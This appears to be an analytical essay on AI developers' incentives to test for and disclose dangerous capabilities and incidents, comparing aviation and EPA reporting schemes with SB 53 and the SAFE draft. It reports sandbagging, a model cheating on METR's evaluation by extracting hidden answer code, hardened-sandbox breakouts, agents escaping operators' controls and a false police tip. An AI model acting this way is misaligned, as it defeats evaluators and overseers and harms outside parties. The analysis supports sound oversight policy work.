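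The framework treats any single result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A result can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold but can't rule it out. Yet if a model scores below a preset level on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High. Deeper investigations, with outside experts or laboratory studies, take place only if the group wants more evidence.

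A model can also lower its own score by performing worse in an evaluation than in real use. OpenAI lists this behaviour, called "sandbagging", among its research topics. METR, a nonprofit that tests developers' models, could become more worried if future models misbehave much less during tests, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

Weak elicitation would be hard to prove, because evaluators could always have tried harder. The quality of the tests also depends on who runs them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is right, it does not show that the tests got worse.

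### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the difference between two generations of models. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one software task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

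| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Suppose a test has ten tasks that take a person 16 hours each, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its horizon is under 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is over 16 hours. If the four disputed tasks are dropped, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 16 hours. Few tasks are long enough to test such a capable model, so a few disputed ones can change the estimate a lot.

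How to score a model that steals the answer depends on what the test is for. Failure is a reasonable score if the test measures whether the model could replace a researcher, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the research. But stealing the answer is part of the evidence when the test measures whether the model could break into protected systems. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

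METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. But a developer that scored such a test privately could choose the rule after seeing the results, report only the 11.3-hour estimate and defend it as standard practice.

METR judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR said it understood this review to be about confidential information and had not changed any conclusions as a result. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

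### Moving the line

A developer can also change the result by redefining the threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to prepare a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The 2026 revision dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

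This threshold may already be within reach. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of access to the company. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

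Whether she is right depends on definitions as much as on data. The policy compares current progress with progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR's main comparison begins in March 2024. The speed-up of 1.9 would become 2.5 if models improved a quarter more slowly in the policy's period than in METR's, or 1.5 if they improved a quarter faster. The policy also concerns what a model can do, not how fast the company is improving overall. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would put the speed-up due to AI at about 1.7.

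OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's. One way to meet it is to achieve a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. If both companies tripled their speed, Anthropic would probably cross its threshold and OpenAI would not meet this test. Readers therefore can't tell which of two developers is more candid by counting the crossings each declares.

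OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor but a weak commitment, because it does not state how certain the company must be that its safeguards work.

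### What developers have declared

Developers announce when a model crosses a threshold, which they would rarely do if penalties strongly suppressed findings. OpenAI treats its recent models as High in biology and called Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic has reported that its models reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

The evidence of Astra's hacking ability was unusually firm. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra found and used two unknown flaws while taking it. With experts guiding the assessment, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI could have stopped at the first test and dismissed the score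 as contaminated.

Other declarations are less firm. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity while saying that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold. This was a precaution, and it can be cheaper than finding out. Let s be the cost of the safeguards, t the cost of a conclusive test and q the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer that tests first and honours the result pays t + q × s on average, while one that goes straight to the safeguards pays s. The precaution is cheaper when

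t > (1 − q) × s.

Suppose q is 70%. If the safeguards cost $10 million, the developer saves money by skipping any test that costs more than $3 million. If they cost $100 million, that threshold rises to $30 million. Developers can reuse many safeguards, so their cost should be highest for the first model at a given capability level and much lower for later ones. Any reluctance to declare a crossing should therefore be strongest for that first model.

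A precautionary label protects the public as well as a firm finding would, if the developer applies the same safeguards. But it leaves the capability unmeasured, so nobody learns which model crossed the threshold first or by how much. OpenAI had described an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as very capable in cybersecurity but not High, and expected later models to cross the threshold soon. The precaution taken with GPT-5.3-Codex can't show whether that earlier judgement was right. Counting models labelled High may also overstate how many crossed the threshold, just as banks' defensive reports overstate money laundering.

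OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the label more firmly in public. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing on social media that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His announcement suggests that OpenAI was not trying to play down the finding.

Capability claims also bring sales and prestige, which fines for turtles never do. Suppose a striking finding earns a developer a benefit b. It then reports when

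f − b < p × F.

If b is larger than f, the developer reports even with no chance of discovery, and may exaggerate. Customers who want to find flaws in their own software have a reason to buy a model that is exceptionally good at finding them, so *Path to Astra* advertises a product as well as announcing a danger. Evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research may likewise please investors while worrying regulators, and METR's report came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

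Few customers will pay for help with a novel biological weapon, although skill in ordinary biology is valuable. If penalties do suppress findings, biological weapons are therefore a better place to look for suppression than hacking. Anthropic's report that its models had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons is consistent with suppression, but equally consistent with an honest negative result. Under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to little more than its existing protections, so any incentive to deny having crossed it would come mainly from the reaction outside the company.

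### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Even a precautionary label can expose a developer to accusations of breaking the law. Soon after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. Besides requiring incident reports, the law prohibits misleading statements about whether a developer follows its own safety framework. According to Fortune, the group argued that OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity, that its framework therefore required safeguards against a misaligned model, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place before deployment.

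OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI holds that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

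The disputed phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards and contains no such condition, so a plain reading favours the Midas Project. OpenAI's interpretation has some basis, since the safeguards are meant to counter the risk described beside them. However, that interpretation makes the safeguards depend on a capability for which the framework sets no High or Critical threshold. OpenAI also offered the clarification only when it launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

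If OpenAI had again called its model very capable but not High, the Midas Project would have had no basis for this complaint. Declaring the model High created the legal risk, so the complaint counts toward the event penalty, f. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

Laws that hold developers to their own policies also give them a reason to promise less. Both companies now have separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Having separate documents may simply make compliance clearer, but it might also help a company argue that its more ambitious promises are not legally binding.

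### Does a reporting duty discourage testing?

Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers must report only what they learn in a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for that assessment, they gain by skipping it or doing it less rigorously. They see this as a reason to keep the duty to report and add minimum requirements, which would prevent developers from avoiding bad results by not testing.

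The minimum testing requirement has to cover quality as well. Suppose ten models have a dangerous capability, which a thorough test detects nine times out of ten and a superficial test three times out of ten. A law that requires only some test could produce three findings, while one that requires thorough testing could produce nine. The law would need to specify details such as how many attempts to run, how to handle refusals and how to score cheating. These details would soon be out of date, since a test that is thorough this year could be superficial next year. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to revise reporting rules, and regulators would need the same power over testing standards.

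They also favour periodic reports, citing evaluation organisations such as METR. When a test must finish just before a release, everyone involved is under pressure to hurry, and a bad result causes the most expensive kind of delay. A report every few months separates testing from the release date and can include models the developer uses only internally. Periodic reporting doesn't remove the incentive to test weakly, because a bad result can still trigger expensive safeguards.

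### Comparisons that could reveal a bias

The most direct check is for an outsider to measure what the developer has already measured, and METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to this. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7, and its report on Opus 5.5, a few weeks earlier, gave at least 1.5. METR's higher figure is consistent with Anthropic understating its progress, but METR attributed the gap with the Haiku figure to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released, and the interval around 1.9 extends down to 1.5. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, but they do not suggest that employees play down what the models can do.

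METR's estimate also isn't fully independent, because it used Anthropic's data and Anthropic's version of a capability index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redaction, so outsiders know that evidence is missing but can't check it.

Some proposed measures would be even harder to check. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

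Analysts can also look for bunching, an excess of results just below the threshold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is one such result, but a single result can't show bunching. If an honest result close to the threshold is equally likely to fall on either side, analysts would need at least six close results, all below it, to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. They would also need scores on a common scale, but OpenAI's final decision rests on "holistic judgment". Precautionary labels further complicate the search because they move close cases above the threshold.

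Data on elicitation effort over time would be more informative. If a developer published the number of attempts, expert hours and amount of computing it used for each evaluation, outsiders could see whether effort fell as its models approached a threshold that triggers costly safeguards. No developer seems to publish such data. Retesting old models with newer methods could also help. It would be suspicious if the corrections were much larger for models that had originally scored just below a threshold than for those that had scored far below it.

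Anthropic's revision is hard to use as a natural experiment, even though it reduced the penalty for some findings on a known date. If the old policy had discouraged declarations, they should increase after the change. But Anthropic's models were also improving faster than before, so declarations could increase even if the company had been candid all along.

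## Reporting systems that protect the reporter from punishment

For half a century, aviation regulators have lowered the event penalty, f, for people who admit mistakes. Many AI proposals borrow from aviation reporting schemes. Those schemes mostly protect individual pilots and air traffic controllers, but reports about AI models mostly come from companies.

### Telling NASA instead of the regulator

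An American pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It then decided that people would report more if NASA received and analysed the reports, because reporters could stay anonymous (FAA, 2021). NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

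The pilot describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA, whose analysts include retired controllers, mechanics and pilots. NASA returns the strip of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing and keeps no copy, so it can't disclose the name later. The FAA's rules also bar it from using the report in an enforcement case.

The FAA may still learn of the event from someone else, such as a controller. It can then record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

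- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Reporting an excluded event can harm the reporter. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the board that investigates them. NASA warns that it forwards these reports with the reporter's name attached.

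For a pilot, the waiver works like free insurance. Suppose a suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay. Filing a report is worth $10,000 if the pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that a controller noticed the mistake, but only $200 if the chance is 1%. The reports therefore probably over-represent mistakes that somebody else could see. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina describes filing a report after another radio call drowned out part of his instructions and he clipped the corner of restricted airspace. A controller could presumably have seen his plane on radar.

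The evidence that the waiver increases reporting is mostly testimony. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012) quotes Connell, of the NASA programme, calling it "a strong inspiration to get information in to us". When the FAA considered changing the scheme in 1979, an opponent of the change told Congress that removing the immunity would be "a return to ignorance". Both may be right, but NASA's system has had some form of waiver from the start, so there is no earlier period without one to compare.

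### Denmark before and after 2001

The evidence from Denmark is better, because reporters there lost confidentiality and later regained it. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to slides by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Chance could explain the drop if the number fell from 20 to 10, but almost certainly not if it fell from 200 to 100.

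Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. According to a paper submitted to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, the reform made it illegal not to report, barred the aviation authority from disclosing reports, and banned prosecuting people based on their own reports. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that an official who breaks the confidentiality rule commits an offence.

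Reports from Danish air traffic controllers are widely said to have risen from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. If the true count, N, had stayed the same, controllers would previously have reported fewer than one event in 60, which is hard to believe. A new legal duty probably also led them to report minor events that nobody had considered reportable before, so part of the increase would come from a wider definition of N. The ICAO paper mentions only "a clear improvement in reporting" after two years.

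The reform lowered f and raised the concealment penalty, F, at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Publicity around the new law may also have helped. The 1998 drop is better evidence about the effect of confidentiality, because the disclosures came first and the new duty to report came three years later.

The European Union adopted a similar approach in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff must report listed events within 72 hours. Employers may not punish them for reporting, and governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still takes precedence.

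The European Commission (2021) examined, among other things, whether the regulation had helped to reduce accidents and deaths. That matters more than the number of reports, but it is very difficult to measure because European airlines have so few fatal accidents that one crash can dominate a year's figures, and because aircraft and training have also changed.

A legal waiver addresses the fear of prosecution but not other reasons for staying silent. Hudson writes in *Drawing the Line* that people in aviation may stay silent because they think a report will make them look unprofessional, or because their superiors don't want to hear the message.

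### Discounts for polluters

The EPA's Audit Policy is a closer model for AI developers because it applies to companies. Since 2000, the EPA has waived the part of a fine based on the violation's seriousness if the company finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. If the company found the violation by chance, that part of the fine falls by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm and violations found through legally required monitoring.

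*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. This fits the reporting condition f < p × F, where f is the penalty for a disclosed violation, p is the chance that an undisclosed one is detected, and F is the penalty if it is. It also suggests that leniency works better when backed by a credible threat of enforcement.

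In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the same researchers found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted some of their enforcement towards other companies.

This is encouraging, but the companies chose whether to disclose. A firm with a new, conscientious manager might disclose old violations and pollute less without one causing the other. A firm that inspectors visit less often will also have fewer violations on record, so the share of inspections that find a violation is a better measure than the total number of violations. Disclosure may be a useful sign of a well-run company even if the discount didn't change how any company behaved.

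### Many reports, but no accident rate

Even a very popular voluntary scheme can't show how often events happen. NASA has received more than a million reports, but people choose whether to send one, and fewer than 20% of the reports enter the public database. If 10,000 events happened in a year and pilots reported a tenth of them, the database would hold fewer than 200. That number can rise because more events happen, pilots report a larger share of them, or analysts change which reports they include.

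New ways of submitting reports can also raise the total. NASA (2021) shows that reports come from separate programmes for airline staff and air traffic controllers, as well as directly from individuals. If an airline joins such a programme, NASA may receive more reports without any change in safety.

These reports are more useful for learning what can go wrong. If a dozen pilots describe the same confusing instruction, that may be enough reason to change it, whatever share of the incidents was reported.

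### What protection costs

Penalties deter some events. Suppose there are 100 events a year and people report 20% of them. Waiving penalties for people who report raises the reporting rate to 80%, but it also makes people less careful, so the number of events rises to 110. The agency now receives 88 reports instead of 20. The waiver is worthwhile if the 68 additional reports prevent more than ten events, or about one for every seven reports. If nobody acts on them, the waiver leads to ten more events a year.

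People injured by a company's mistake also have a claim to know what happened, because they need that information to seek compensation. Strict secrecy protects the company at their expense. Lawsuits and investigations can also reveal information that no voluntary scheme would, such as OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control.

The waiver for pilots rests on the idea that punishing an honest mistake achieves little. That argument is much weaker for a company that spends months planning a test, decides which safeguards to switch off and benefits from finishing sooner. Even if the company didn't intend an escape, it chose to risk one, and punishing that choice could change the next one. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the recent incidents.

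A company that learns a journalist is about to publish could also file a report the day before and claim the waiver. A report can be misleading, as Cruise's crash report was, so a sensible scheme would protect only complete and truthful ones.

NASA's system avoids many of these problems by excluding accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and recent offenders. An AI reporting system with the same exclusions would leave out much of what the public worries about. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, harmed an outside company and might involve crimes. A developer with a recent violation would also not qualify for a waiver.

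### Lenient on the event, harsh on silence

Denmark's law protects people who report and penalizes those who don't. The EPA similarly keeps the full fine for violations that companies hide. Many countries give immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses and penalize the others heavily. This works because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer usually has no such partner, but its own employees could create similar pressure if they might report a problem before the developer does.

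How much protection is needed depends on what f consists of. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in fines, $10 million in lawsuits and $10 million in lost customers. If it hides the incident and somebody finds out, it loses all of that plus a $100 million penalty for concealment. A company that weighs only costs reports if it thinks the chance of discovery is above the threshold below:

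| Rule | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 23% |
| Regulator waives the fine | 15% |
| Regulator waives the fine, and the report brings no lawsuits | 8% |
| No protection, but double the penalty for concealment | 13% |

Doubling the penalty for concealment encourages reporting slightly more than waiving the fine does, and the company still pays for the incident itself. This is a good argument for accountability. But if the chance of discovery is only 5%, none of these rules is enough to get companies to report, and a harsher penalty for concealing known problems can discourage a company from looking for them.

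### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes how members would jointly analyse confidential reports of incidents and near misses to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

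Members would report when an AI system enters an outside system without authorisation, exposes confidential information or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would notify the affected organisation as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days "when appropriate", and an account of repairs would follow within 90 days.

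The draft would require a developer to report what its agent did even if the developer believed the agent was in a simulation. This closes a loophole, since several of the 2026 incidents began in tests that were supposed to be isolated.

SAFE offers companies no legal safe harbour in return, Axios notes. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agents' actions and login credentials, and a plaintiff's lawyer could ask a court to order them to hand these over. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share, but Cybersecurity Dive points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents, don't belong to the alliance.

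The comparison with aviation is also confused. An Nvidia executive compared the agents' logs to a flight recorder and said the exchange was modelled on NASA's system. Flight recorders are mainly for investigating accidents, and NASA's system excludes accidents. SAFE would take NASA's voluntary, no-blame approach to collecting the detailed evidence used in accident investigations, but it would have no public investigator or waiver.

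### Proposals to change California's law

Developers send their SB 53 reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report confidentially. According to the California Legislature's summary, the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The exemption keeps a journalist from getting a report this way, but it doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the report's release. The attorney general enforces the law's penalties.

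In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development.

This would help with incidents that developers miss because they aren't looking. The definition is fairly narrow, though, because agents can fill a public wiki with messages, or submit visa applications through an open government form, without getting past any security. Automated monitoring also has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

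California's own recommendations came out in November 2026 in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to CalMatters, they include cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and giving whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The state would license independent auditors and might assign them to developers itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, auditors would give regulators unredacted findings. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them.

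The recommendations would mostly raise p rather than lower f. They could even raise f, because the state would gain the power to shut down a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, and a developer's own report could provide the evidence. CalMatters describes this power as a response to companies that refuse to act, so a developer that reports a problem and contains it may face little risk of a shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says companies should also have verified procedures for shutting down their own models.

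A shorter deadline may matter less than better monitoring. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline of 48 hours from discovery could have shortened the delay by a few days, while better monitoring might have shortened it by two months.

| | Who holds the reports | Legal protection for the reporter | Anonymity | Duty to investigate | Publication |
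|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | NASA | No fine or suspension for unintentional violations | NASA removes names | None for the pilot; NASA analyses reports | Selected reports and bulletins, without names |
| SAFE draft | The exchange itself | None | Confidential reports | Members preserve evidence and report repairs; joint analysis | Preliminary report within 30 days, if appropriate |
| SB 53 now | The state | Exempt from public records requests | The state knows the developer | – | Annual summary without names, from 2027 |
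| OpenAI's requests | – | – | – | Monitoring during training and tests | – |
| California's recommendations | The state | More whistleblowers covered | – | State investigates after a shutdown order | – |

Dashes mark points on which the rule or proposal described above has no specific provision.

### Academic and federal designs

Academic proposals mostly address what a report should contain and who can send one. Sidhu and colleagues provide monitoring guidelines and a reporting template, and note that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. GovAI recommends including near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

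MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a system for outside researchers to report flaws. Its designers tested their ideas with hundreds of people who try to break AI models. Outside researchers don't lose customers when they report a flaw in someone else's product, so this approach largely avoids the event penalty a developer faces. But it can't reveal an incident inside a company's test environment.

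Some designers of reporting systems want reports to be usable in court. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts in AI security, considers whether reports should help to establish liability and supply evidence for legal proceedings. Legal use would make reports more rigorous, but it would also give a company's lawyers a strong reason to keep them short. Hoefer makes the same point about candid reports, which show what engineers knew and when.

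Others see the reports mainly as evidence for future rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks and that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If that is the main purpose, the state could promise not to use a report against the company that filed it, but still be free to prove the same facts from other sources. The FAA already accepts a similar limit on its use of reports.

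The US government has also begun to build a reporting channel. In October 2026 three agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an agent escapes its operator's controls, and set up ways to share information about these incidents and near misses. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the closest equivalent to NASA because it sets standards and doesn't fine companies. But Hoefer reports that a White House task force had said days earlier that developers must disclose incidents immediately, so companies may not feel safe reporting through the channel.

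### Anonymity among a handful of companies

Leaving the name off a report protects a pilot better than an AI developer, because there are far more pilots. If 100,000 pilots could have made a particular mistake, it would take about 17 yes-or-no details, each ruling out half of those left, to identify the right one. With five AI developers, two or three would be enough. The date, the type of model and the outside system it entered would often identify the company.

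SAFE's rules would make it even easier to identify the member that reported an incident. An affected organisation that receives a prompt notice knows which company sent it and could publish its own account, as Hugging Face did. The evidence members must keep would also identify them to anyone who saw it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that reporting systems could leak data or become targets for attack, and one leak from a central store could expose every member.

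Publishing only summaries would help protect the reporter's identity. If the state waited until three developers had reported the same kind of failure and then described it without details, readers could not tell which company reported first. But the warning might come months late, and a failure unique to one developer would never appear. If SB 53's annual summary lists one incident in a year when only one was in the news, removing the company's name would not hide which company reported it.

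An employee's name is easier to hide than a company's. An engineer could report to an outside body that cannot fine anyone, much as a pilot reports to NASA. The company might still guess who reported if only four people had seen the logs, so the engineer would also need legal protection from retaliation. California's proposal to cover contractors and former employees would help, because people who have left can speak without risking their job, and contractors may have seen the same logs.
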